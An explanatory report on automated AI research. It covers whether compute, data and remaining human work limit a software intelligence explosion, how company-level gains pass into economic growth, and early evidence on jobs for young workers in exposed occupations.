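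Improvements also spread between companies. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.8 from their own work, and each gains 0.3 from the other's published papers, software and departing staff. Neither would accelerate alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. A laboratory that measured only its own loop would miss this effect. Burtsev's model is theoretical, and he doesn't estimate the reproduction number for any real laboratory.

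An acceleration can also end because the elasticities change. In Burtsev's model, research gets harder as a given approach to AI nears its limits, and the reproduction number eventually falls below 1 unless someone finds a new approach. Some parts of training have limits that are easy to calculate. For instance, if the programs running on the chips are at 50% of their maximum efficiency, AI agents can make them at most twice as fast.

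The same thing happens when AI can improve only part of the process. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a training run that needs two algorithms, whose compute requirements add together. Suppose each accounts for half of the total and AI agents can improve only one of them. Efficiency rises quickly at first, and total elasticity may well be above 1 in the early data. But even if the agents reduced that algorithm's compute to zero, the training run would still need half as much compute as before.

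## Limits from compute, data and remaining human work

AI agents could increase research labour much faster than laboratories can add chips. How much this would speed up research depends on whether extra labour can make up for a shortage of experimental compute, the computing power used to test ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note from the research organisation Forethought, describes this shortage as one of the strongest objections to the idea that automated research could keep accelerating without more hardware.

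### A worked example of substitution

Suppose that research labour L and experimental compute X have equal weight in producing research output Y:

Y = (½L^ρ + ½X^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Both inputs start at 1. The exponent ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. Inputs are complements if more of one achieves little without more of the other, as with lorries and drivers. They are substitutes if either can replace much of the other.

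If agents raise labour 100-fold while compute stays fixed, the increase in output depends on ρ. When ρ is −1, output rises about 2-fold, to 1 / (½ × 0.01 + ½). When ρ is 0.5, it rises about 30-fold, to (½ × 10 + ½)². As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes √L × √X, the Cobb-Douglas case, and output rises 10-fold.

| Relationship | ρ | Labour ×2 | Labour ×10 | Labour ×100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
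| Strong complements | −1 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Weaker complements | −0.2 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 0 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| Good substitutes | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

Compute may well matter more than labour. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give it a weight of about two thirds. With that weight, in the Cobb-Douglas case, 100 times the labour raises output only 4.6-fold. The effective return to research also falls to about a third of its measured value, below the level needed for acceleration.

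But the formula leaves out more efficient algorithms, which can get around the limit. If they halve the compute an experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. Both inputs then grow with efficiency, so research can still accelerate even if the inputs are strong complements. This doesn't help a laboratory that uses each gain to build a more capable model and then has to test its ideas on equally capable models.

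### Estimates from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour and compute substitute for each other at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so if the two inputs are good substitutes, the laboratories should have bought much more compute per employee. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. It equals 1 / (1 − ρ), where ρ is the substitution parameter of the production function. Values of σ above 1 indicate substitutes, and values below 1 complements.

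Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in two ways. The first treats all research compute alike. The second counts how many experiments a laboratory could run with models as large as its latest ones, because testing an idea for a larger model may take a larger experiment.

| Data used | σ, all research compute | σ, frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
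| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method for compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Using all the data, the first method suggests that labour and compute are good substitutes. The second gives a negative elasticity of substitution, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

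The two methods disagree because they measure the price of compute differently. Laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on compute as the price of a unit of computing fell, which suggests that compute and labor are substitutes. But a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages, and a growing budget share at a rising price suggests that they are complements.

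Neither result is reliable. Whitfill and Wu lacked research compute figures for most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The headcounts include staff who don't do research, and many of the wage figures come from sources such as job advertisements. If total compute were the right measure, as the first method requires, controlling for the size of training runs should barely change the estimate, but it changes the result from substitutes to complements. Even without that control, calculating compute prices another way lowers σ to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements.

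Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, or asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice as many researchers or twice the compute. But doubling labour would reveal little, because it raises output by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 in every row of the first table. A tenfold or hundredfold increase would separate the cases much better. Laboratories could not hire that many people for a test, but they could run that many more agents. If adding them hardly changed progress, experimental compute would be the limit.

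### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

Better researchers may need less compute because they can learn from smaller experiments. If results at a thousandth of frontier scale carry over to full-sized models, a laboratory can run a thousand small experiments with the compute needed for one full-sized one. People already test ideas on small models, so AI researchers would reduce the need for compute only if they became better than people at predicting which results will carry over. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, identifies whether small-scale results carry over as a central question, because some important improvements may not show up in small models.

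Better researchers could also choose their experiments more carefully. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run 1,000 experiments a year, and one in 100 leads to an improvement. Researchers who raised the success rate to one in 20 would find 50 improvements a year instead of 10. The gain could not exceed 100-fold, because at that point every experiment would succeed.

Judgement can replace testing only to the extent that good designs follow a pattern. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, considers an extreme case in which the quality of every design is an independent random draw, so researchers can find better designs only by running more tests. If similar designs tend to perform similarly, or if theory can be used to predict which will work, a good researcher can rule out most of them without a test.

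Machine learning has many such patterns, but agents don't yet make full use of them. In METR's speedrun test, GPT-5.5 made up for weak judgement by running hundreds of trials that each used little compute. A laboratory could check whether this is changing by giving each new generation of agents the same amount of compute for experiments. If later generations found no more improvements than earlier ones, better judgement would not be easing the compute limit.

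### Algorithms that pay off mainly at large scale

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had cut the compute needed to train a language model of a given quality 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which algorithms were responsible by removing modern improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half of the compute. Together with the switch from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one word at a time, they reduced the compute needed 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Including published estimates for improvements the team didn't test raised the total to only about 76-fold.

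Much of the missing progress seems to appear only at larger scales. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at several sizes, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as they set a more demanding target. They extrapolated the trend to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023:

| Change | Reduction in compute needed |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold |
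| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold |
| All combined | About 3,360-fold |

The first two changes help more at larger scales, and they account for 88% of the total if each doubling counts equally.

Measured progress can come from growing compute rather than new ideas. Suppose a laboratory trains the same type of transformer every year but uses more compute each time. The transformer's efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because its advantage over the LSTM increases with scale, but it doesn't grow at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

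If compute stopped growing, this part of measured progress would stop too. The earlier calculation of whether AI research sustains its own acceleration assumed that efficiency triples every year, but Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for small scales is closer to 1.5-fold. With that figure, each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make research about 42% more productive, rather than 15%, for the acceleration to sustain itself. New methods would also be harder to discover, because an idea that only works at large scale looks unimpressive in a small test.

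The evidence for this is partly extrapolated. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's size, so a small error in the trend would greatly change the result at 2023 scale. The experiments also cover only pretraining and include no methods from after 2023, so they leave out reasoning models and most of the recent work on reinforcement learning.

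Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large scales but explain this differently. Laboratories knew that their compute would keep growing, so they looked for methods that would work well with more of it and had little reason to look for ones that make the best use of a fixed amount. If compute stopped growing, researchers could start looking for those methods, and agents improving themselves on fixed hardware would have a strong reason to do so.

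The NanoGPT speedrun gives this explanation some support. The contributors' 33-fold speed-up on a fixed set of chips equals roughly sixfold a year. That is much faster than the 1.5-fold estimate, although the contest measures time rather than the number of calculations, and many of its tricks may not work for other models. A better test would measure efficiency every year at several fixed amounts of compute. If progress continued only at the largest scale, even when researchers were trying to improve small models, the limit would be real rather than a result of what laboratories chose to work on.

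### Growth spurts when only part of the work improves

A burst of progress fades, as in the earlier example of two algorithms, when training requires two processes and agents can improve only one of them. The total cost is

total cost = cost of process 1 + cost of process 2

In this example, the process that agents can't improve costs 10 units and the other process costs 90. The table shows what happens if agents make the second process ten times cheaper every year.

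| Year | Process 1 | Process 2 | Total cost | Overall gain that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 5.3-fold |
| 2 | 10 | 0.9 | 10.9 | 1.7-fold |
| 3 | 10 | 0.09 | 10.09 | 1.1-fold |

The agents do equally well every year, but almost all the benefit comes in the first two years. At the start, making the second process 1% cheaper cuts the total cost by 0.9%. By year 2, the same 1% reduction cuts the total cost by less than 0.1%, so the feedback from better models to better training almost disappears.

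Work that only people can do limits how much agents can speed up research. If a project takes 100 days and 10 of those days are work that only people can do, agents can never make it more than ten times faster. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models the effect of AI on a research field as depending on the share of tasks it does, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. Faster agents improve only productivity. To get past the limit, agents would have to take over some of the 10 days of human work, for example by reviewing results reliably enough that people no longer need to.

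Laboratories could detect this limit early from their own records. As agents got better, the work they can't improve would take up a growing share of cost or time. Experiments might finish overnight, for example, and then a week might pass before someone decided what to do next.

Gains also shrink as a process nears its own limit, such as a chip's maximum speed. This should happen whether people or agents do the work.

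### The apple-picking model

Agents can also run out of improvements that they are able to find while plenty remain for people. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare this to a robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. If the robot can reach a share λ of the apples, the fraction left on the tree is

λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

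Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples. Suppose agents can reach half of the apples, and r_H is 0.1 and r_A is 0.5 per $1,000 spent. Spending $2,000 on agents alone leaves 68% of the apples unfound, compared with 82% for people alone. Spending $10,000 leaves 50% with agents alone and 37% with people alone. The best way to spend $10,000 is to put about $2,800 into agents and then switch to people, which leaves 30%.

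In this model, a new agent brings a one-time jump in progress, after which people continue at their old rate. A second copy of the agent adds little because the first has already found most of the improvements within its reach. In early 2026, Cunningham and Shetty thought, on what they call a very loose reading of the evidence, that agents could improve well-studied algorithms as much as a month of professional work would. To go further, the agents would need a better model or better tools.

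Agents' results so far mostly fit the model. In METR's speedrun test, the agents' gains levelled off while human contributors kept making progress. In Karpathy's *autoresearch*, an agent tried about 700 changes over two days and found about 20 that together cut training time by 11%. Karpathy called the changes real but not groundbreaking research. People working on the speedrun invented an optimizer called Muon that cut training time by 21%, whereas two of the records credited to AI systems saved about 1% each. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because Muon came early, when a run still took 31 minutes and more was left to improve.

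Automated research can keep producing gains after agents have found the easy improvements. When a person invents a new architecture, agents can tune its settings, and each new model may find improvements that the last one couldn't. With frequent releases, a series of small gains would look like smooth progress. Progress would become self-sustaining if each generation found enough improvements to give the next an even larger gain. Laboratories could test for this by having each new model continue the research from where the previous one stopped. If the gains kept shrinking while the models scored higher on other tests, that would suggest that the easy improvements are running out.

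### Dependence on new data

Better data can be mistaken for better algorithms, because both reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that most software progress has come from better data. An agent that only edits code could not continue that kind of progress by itself.

How serious this limit is depends on where the data come from. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering poor text out of the pretraining data gives a one-time boost. Post-training data may be easier to expand, since agents could help design the tasks and automatic scoring that reinforcement learning needs. This is easier for programming and mathematics, where software can check an answer, than for work whose results take months to judge.

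Forethought replies that software progress means getting the same capabilities from less data as well as less compute, so an acceleration in software doesn't depend on a growing supply of data. But if much of the past progress came from people collecting better data, the past rate of software progress doesn't show how quickly algorithms come to need less data. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data. For example, a laboratory could train models with last year's and this year's methods on the same data. If most of the year's improvement disappeared, that would mean progress depends on new data.

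### Chips, power and spending on experiments

Experiments and other development work already use most of the R&D compute budget. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese companies that published their accounts before going public.

| Company | Compute spending on research and development | Share for final training runs |
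|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. The shares are estimates, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% without its video models. They show that laboratories value experiments highly, but they do not show that extra labour would be useless without more experiments, because a laboratory in the Cobb-Douglas case might divide its budget in the same way.

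The supply of chips is still growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that installed Nvidia computing power doubles every 10 months. Cunningham and colleagues cite a newer estimate for AI chips in general, which has capacity doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, capacity would be about 390 times as large after five years. No one could afford that unless chips became much cheaper or AI earned far more than it does now.

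Longer training runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI, which expects runs to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. After that, laboratories would need more or faster chips to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

Data centres also need land, electricity and local consent. Local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects cancelled over the past three years were worth $85 billion, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Companies may have moved some of these projects elsewhere, and the figures don't show how many others went ahead. They are evidence that local opposition obstructs some projects, but not of a general shortage of power or sites.

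As long as laboratories keep adding both chips and AI labour, nobody can tell from their overall progress which of the two is limiting it. A clearer test would be a laboratory whose new data centre opened a year late while its agents kept improving. If its research slowed to the pace at which it was adding chips, while rivals with enough chips kept speeding up, compute would be the limit.

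## From better models to company output and economic growth

A company gains nothing from a better model until it has tested, approved and deployed it, and agents speed up only part of the whole process. Suppose a change takes 50 working days from first idea to full release. Developing the model takes 10 of those days, and the other 40 are spent on getting access to data, live testing, review and roll-out. If agents make development ten times faster, it takes one day, but the whole change still takes 41 days, so delivery is only 1.22 times faster.

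For a development share s and a development speed-up of k, the formula is

delivery speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

| Development's share of delivery time | Development 10 times faster | Instant development |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 3.57 | 5.00 |

A company can also work on many changes at once, in which case its output depends on the resources they share. A platform with room for 20 week-long live tests at a time can test about 1,000 changes a year, however many its agents write. Agents can still help by trying hundreds of versions offline and sending only the best to a live test. The 1.22 figure leaves out this benefit, which is probably largest where engineers used to test their first reasonable idea because they had no time to look for a better one.

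### Where gains should arrive first

In many industries, the longest step is waiting for an outcome that the company can trust. The table below uses the waits from the earlier examples and assumes that agents cut development from ten days to one in every field. The driving rows use the pace at which Waymo's fleet drove in the first half of 2026.

| Field | Evidence | Wait | Speed-up of the full cycle |
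|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Live test | 1 week | 2.1 |
| Driving | 800,000 miles without an injury crash, by a tenth of the fleet | 2 weeks | 1.6 |
| Fraud detection | Disputed payments | 4 weeks | 1.3 |
| Driving | 275 million miles without a death, by the whole fleet | 16 months | 1.02 |
| Credit scoring | Defaults | 18 months | 1.02 |

Gains should therefore arrive first in recommendation and advertising, then in fraud detection, and last in credit scoring. Driving is harder to place because the effect on injury crashes can be measured within weeks, while the effect on deaths takes longer. Changes that make a model cheaper to run without altering its predictions, such as Meta's new kernels, should bring gains even sooner than those in recommendation, because they can be checked against a reference program almost at once.

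The first gains may not be the largest. Video platforms have run live tests for years and already made most of the easy improvements, which may be why the agents' gains at YouTube were a few hundredths of a percent. A lender that updates its model once a year may have more improvements left to find.

A company's gain can also exceed the economy's. If an advertiser moves its budget from one platform to another because the second has a better ad ranker, the first platform's loss offsets the second's gain. Similarly, a lender's lower default rate overstates the gain to the economy if the risky borrowers go to another lender.

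### Narrow and broad capability

AI models could improve quickly at research without improving much at the work that other industries need. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, and broad capability, which raises economic output. The feedback loop within AI research needs only the narrow kind. A model could get better at writing training code, and so speed up its own development, while remaining poor at settling insurance claims.

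The earlier condition for self-sustaining acceleration still applies to algorithms, with narrow capability in place of capability in general. Broad capability has to meet a stricter condition if its link to algorithms is weakening:

E + s > 1

E is the total elasticity of new improvements with respect to existing efficiency. The "pass-through" is the percentage by which broad capability rises when efficiency rises by 1%, and s is the elasticity of that pass-through with respect to efficiency. If s is negative, each further 1% gain in efficiency does less for practical work.

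Suppose E is 1.2 and s is −0.3. After a tenfold rise in efficiency, algorithms improve 58% faster than before, but broad capability grows 21% more slowly.

The effect of better models on company output could weaken because practical work needs data that laboratories can't easily produce, such as loan outcomes. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimization tasks, so they could plausibly surpass people in algorithm design first.

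Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect the narrow kind to extend to other work that software can check, including programming, much of mathematics and perhaps the computational chemistry behind new materials. Some of this acceleration would reach the wider economy, but very unevenly. They also admit that the clean division between the two capabilities is a simplification. An agent trying only to raise a benchmark score might discover an algorithm that learns a new job from a few examples, and narrow progress would then quickly become broad.

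### From one industry to the whole economy

Growth accounting provides a simple rule for adding up the gains of different industries:

growth in the economy's productivity = sum of (industry's weight × growth in its productivity)

Productivity here means total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. If each industry's productivity is measured using value added, its weight in the economy's productivity growth is its share of GDP. For example, if an industry that makes up 2% of GDP becomes 10% more productive, the economy's productivity rises by 0.2%.

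The same reasoning applies to tasks. If AI cut costs by 15% on tasks that make up 5% of the economy, productivity would rise by 0.75% in total, or less than 0.1% a year over a decade. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated a similar gain, less than 0.1 percentage points of extra total factor productivity growth a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and calculated 0.7 points a year. Over ten years, Acemoglu's estimate implies a gain of at most 1%, and theirs implies about 7%.

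Acemoglu's figure is now mainly of historical interest because he calculated it before research agents could do much of the work in this report's earlier examples. The rule itself still holds for small changes, and it explains why even major progress in AI would barely affect GDP if it stayed inside AI laboratories.

The rule needs care for large improvements because the weights change. When a product becomes much cheaper and people buy only a little more of it, its share of spending falls, so the next improvement gets less weight.

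### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds this effect into a model of the whole economy. In the model, production consists of many tasks, each of which people or machines can do. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, and the scarcest are the "weak links". If every task but one had unlimited output, total output would equal the output of that last task.

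Suppose software work makes up 2% of the economy and the elasticity is 0.5. If software became free and unlimited, output would rise by about 2%, or by about 4% if everyone who used to write software moved to other work.

In the model, a company replaces a worker with a machine as soon as the two cost the same, so it saves nothing at first. It gains later because machines keep improving faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machine productivity has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour productivity. With wages and machine prices unchanged, a machine that just matches a worker's cost today would do the task about 26% more cheaply in ten years.

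AI could cut the cost of a task far more quickly than that, but weak links limit the benefit. If a task accounts for 1% of a company's costs, making it free within a year directly saves the company at most 1%. To keep growing, the company has to move on to new tasks.

History supports this. Jones and Tonetti calculate that US businesses would have lost 87% of their growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 if they had kept using machines only for the tasks that machines did in 1950. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, attributes only around half of past growth to automation. The share is also uncertain because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to judge which tasks companies had automated in each year. They call this a "heroic measurement" and label their draft preliminary.

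They then simulated the future in two ways, both with a feedback loop in which automation produces new ideas and new ideas allow more automation.

| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| AI continues the historical pattern of US business | Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry | Growth explodes, with infinite income around 2060 |

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) illustrates the argument with a simple example. Computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones argues that growth can't accelerate much until AI has taken over the vast majority of such tasks. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he still expects AI capabilities to keep growing very rapidly and thinks AI will probably be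 the most transformative technology of the modern era.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the disagreement between the two groups largely to weak links. It quotes Jones and Tonetti's forecast that output will be 4% higher by 2040, or about 0.3% a year. Many people in AI companies would find that absurdly low.

Optimists have two good replies. First, the evidence comes from machines that could each do only a few tasks, such as harvesting or welding. An AI system that could learn almost any job might remove the weak links too. Second, the claim that switching to a machine saves nothing depends on machines improving gradually. If a new model suddenly does a task for a tenth of a worker's wage, the company saves 90% of that wage from the first day.

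But both replies require AI to do ordinary work, not just AI research. In a review of what would happen if AI could do essentially all work, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically. Automating research would bring that transformation sooner, but it might not be enough to cause it alone.

### Feedback between sectors

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, get much faster growth when they account for the links between fields of research. Better AI software can help design better chips, which can run more AI workers, who improve the software further and also help with research in other fields. Davidson and colleagues call this the technological feedback loop. In a second, economic loop, higher output pays for more research and computing.

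Two sectors can accelerate together, like the two laboratories in the earlier example. Suppose a 1% improvement in software speeds up further software improvement by 0.8% and hardware improvement by 0.2%. A 1% improvement in hardware speeds up further hardware improvement by 0.7% and software improvement by 0.5%. Neither sector could accelerate alone, because 0.8 and 0.7 are both below 1. Growth is explosive if the product of the links between the sectors is greater than the product of the two shortfalls:

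0.2 × 0.5 > (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.7)

The left side is 0.10 and the right side is 0.06, so growth in these two sectors would accelerate. With more sectors, the elasticities form a matrix. Growth is explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is greater than 1. This eigenvalue is a measure of the combined strength of all the loops.

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, explains the four economists' results for a general audience. In the simplest version of their model, the outcome depends on labour's share of income, how quickly research gets harder in technology sectors, and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector. If AI did the same share of tasks in every sector, a share of 13% would be enough for explosive growth, and 8% would double the ordinary growth rate. Automating a task in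 hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, because chip research has run into diminishing returns much more slowly than other fields.

If the economy is only just above the threshold, output may still take many decades to explode. But in one simulation, which rests on several assumptions, the economy reaches a singularity (the date at which the model's output becomes infinite) within six years.

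1. AI does all software research. The simulation doesn't predict when this will happen.
2. AI also does 5% of the tasks in every other sector.
3. Tasks that only people can do never hold back the rest, because the model combines tasks in the Cobb-Douglas form.
4. Research keeps getting harder at rates in line with past trends.
5. Extra output turns into extra computing power. Davidson and colleagues say that physical limits on building it could slow the process.

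One of the four, Anton Korinek, now heads a group at Anthropic that studies the economics of transformative AI. He did this research at the University of Virginia before joining the company.

### Do bottlenecks overturn the result?

According to the paper's abstract, bottlenecks do not overturn the result "if task automation advances sufficiently fast". The table below shows how much depends on that condition, using a simple calculation that ignores physical capital. The middle column uses the Cobb-Douglas form, as the six-year simulation does. The last column sets the elasticity of substitution at 0.5 and lets people move to the tasks that AI can't do.

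| Share of tasks AI does | Output after a millionfold rise in AI labour, Cobb-Douglas | Highest possible output, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 times as high | 1.1 times what people alone produce |
| 13% | 6 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 1,000 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 250,000 times | 100 times |

With 5% of tasks automated and an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited AI labour could raise output by only 11%. Explosive growth would stop almost immediately outside the software laboratories. Automating 13% of tasks, which is enough for explosive growth in the simplest version of the model, could raise output by at most 32%.

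In this example, the limit doubles every time the share of tasks left to people falls by 29%. If each fall takes five years, output can double every five years, which would be extraordinary growth but only exponential. For growth to be explosive, each fall has to take less time than the one before.

The claim therefore holds only if automation accelerates across the whole economy, including kitchens, building sites and hospitals, and the paper's abstract doesn't show that this will happen. In their column, Davidson and colleagues likewise call bottlenecks an important feature of the economics of AI and describe their result as "a statement about possibility". They disagree with Jones and Tonetti mainly about how quickly AI will take over the remaining tasks, and neither model can settle that without data from companies.

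### What companies report so far

Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 5,000 executives about AI's effects on their companies. As Cunningham and colleagues report, nine in ten said AI had had no impact on productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years.

The executives surveyed expect AI to raise productivity by just under 0.5% a year, which is between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's, although they may mean something slightly different by productivity than economists do. The survey's main strength is that it covers whole companies, so it includes the effects of delays in testing and approval that studies of single tasks miss. But it records the opinions of executives, who can't observe what their companies would have produced without AI, and a gain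 of 1% is hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in sales.

Workers report far larger effects than companies do, including the uplifts of 1.4 to 2 times in METR's survey. But a 2025 study by Joel Becker and colleagues found that AI tools lowered the productivity of experienced open-source developers. Even if the workers are right, their employers' output would rise much less wherever coding is a small part of delivering a product, as with the 41-day change.

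The survey can also be used to estimate roughly how weak the economic feedback loop is at present. If AI models gain 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the resulting 45 points over three years raise output by 0.8%, each point adds about 0.02%. A 1% increase in training compute adds about 0.065 points, so it would raise national output by only about 0.001%, which is far too little to finance much further research.

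For a single AI company, the loop is much stronger. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue grows about threefold a year. If the same 15 points account for all of that growth, a 1% increase in training compute raises revenue by about 0.5%. This is an upper estimate, since marketing, new products and falling prices also bring in customers. Investors also fund much of the companies' research, so the companies can grow for some time on expected revenue. In the long run, though, customers will pay only if AI is worth it to them. If productivity in the rest of the economy grows too slowly, the economy may not be able to support ever larger investments in AI, which Cunningham and colleagues call running "out of GDP".

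GDP may also miss some of the benefits. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026) used online choice experiments to measure how much money people would want for giving up AI chatbots. They estimated that the value to users, beyond what users pay, is substantially greater than the companies' revenue. Someone who gets useful medical or legal advice from a free chatbot is better off, but national output hardly changes.

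### Slow diffusion or low potential?

Small effects so far don't show how large the effects will eventually be. The two economies below have the same average gain today.

| | Slow diffusion | Low potential |
|---|---|---|
| Companies making full use of AI | 5% | 50% |
| Productivity gain at those companies | 10% | 1% |
| Average gain today | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Average gain once every company uses AI fully | 10% | 1% |

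The executives' answers are consistent with both columns. In the first column, 95% of companies really have gained nothing. In the second, half have gained 1%, but many executives at those companies may not have noticed the gain.

Weak links inside companies would produce a third pattern. Even if every engineer used agents all day, output might barely rise because each change would have to wait for a reviewer. Automating the reviews would help in that case, but waiting for more companies to adopt AI wouldn't.

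Cunningham and colleagues want data that link AI use on particular tasks to company or industry output, and that track this link as models improve. It would also help to follow companies that keep the same model for a year or two. If their gains kept growing as they reorganized their work around the model, slow diffusion would be the better explanation. If the gains levelled off within a few months and then rose only when a company automated its approvals, the obstacle would be weak links.

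## Jobs, wages and market concentration

Automated research can affect the jobs of both the people who build models and the people whose work those models can do. When a lender's agent improves a credit model, the agent does some of an engineer's work. Credit models already did some of a loan officer's work long before research agents existed, so faster research threatens the loan officer's job only if the better model lets the lender automate decisions now made by people.

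### Which tasks change

| Occupation | Work that research agents can do | Work that the finished model does | Work that may grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineer | Editing code, running and scoring experiments | Little | Choosing goals, reviewing changes |
| Credit analyst | Preparing data, drafting models | Scoring routine applications | Borderline cases, explaining refusals |
| Model validator | Writing tests, drafting reports | Little | Checking a larger number of model versions |
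| Professional driver | None | Driving | Remote assistance, fleet maintenance |

The last column is mostly inferred from the earlier examples, because few employers have published records of how their staff's tasks have changed. Meta comes closest, reporting that three engineers covered models that would previously have required 16. Such a company can employ fewer engineers or improve more models. Meta did at least some of the latter, since its agents updated ad models that nobody had had time to work on.

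In finance, many entry-level jobs consist of drafting, searching, basic analysis and coding, all of which language models speed up. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) says a firm could respond by shrinking its junior teams or by keeping them the same size and having them do deeper analysis, and it leaves the net effect on employment open. Model validators may even gain work if agents elsewhere in the bank produce new model versions faster than the bank can check them.

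Drivers are in a different position, because the finished model does their main task. Waymo's cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. If a full-time driver covers 40,000 miles a year, that pace matches the annual work of about 5,000 drivers. The number of driving jobs lost will depend on how quickly companies add cars and enter new cities, and faster research affects both only indirectly.

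*The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites a survey by the National Association of Colleges and Employers in which the median planned change in hiring from the class of 2026 was a rise of 5.6%, compared with a fall of 2.4% in the previous autumn's survey. These plans don't show a collapse in demand for graduates, but they cover all kinds of graduate job and may differ from actual hiring.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

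The best-known evidence of an effect on jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the same set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They used GPT-4 ratings to rank occupations by how much of the work language models could do, then divided the occupations into five groups.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (1 − 0.89/1.10). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

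The gap came from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before. The losses were largest in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising in those where people mostly use it to help them do the task themselves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that language models substitute for knowledge that people learn from books and courses, and complement knowledge that comes from experience.

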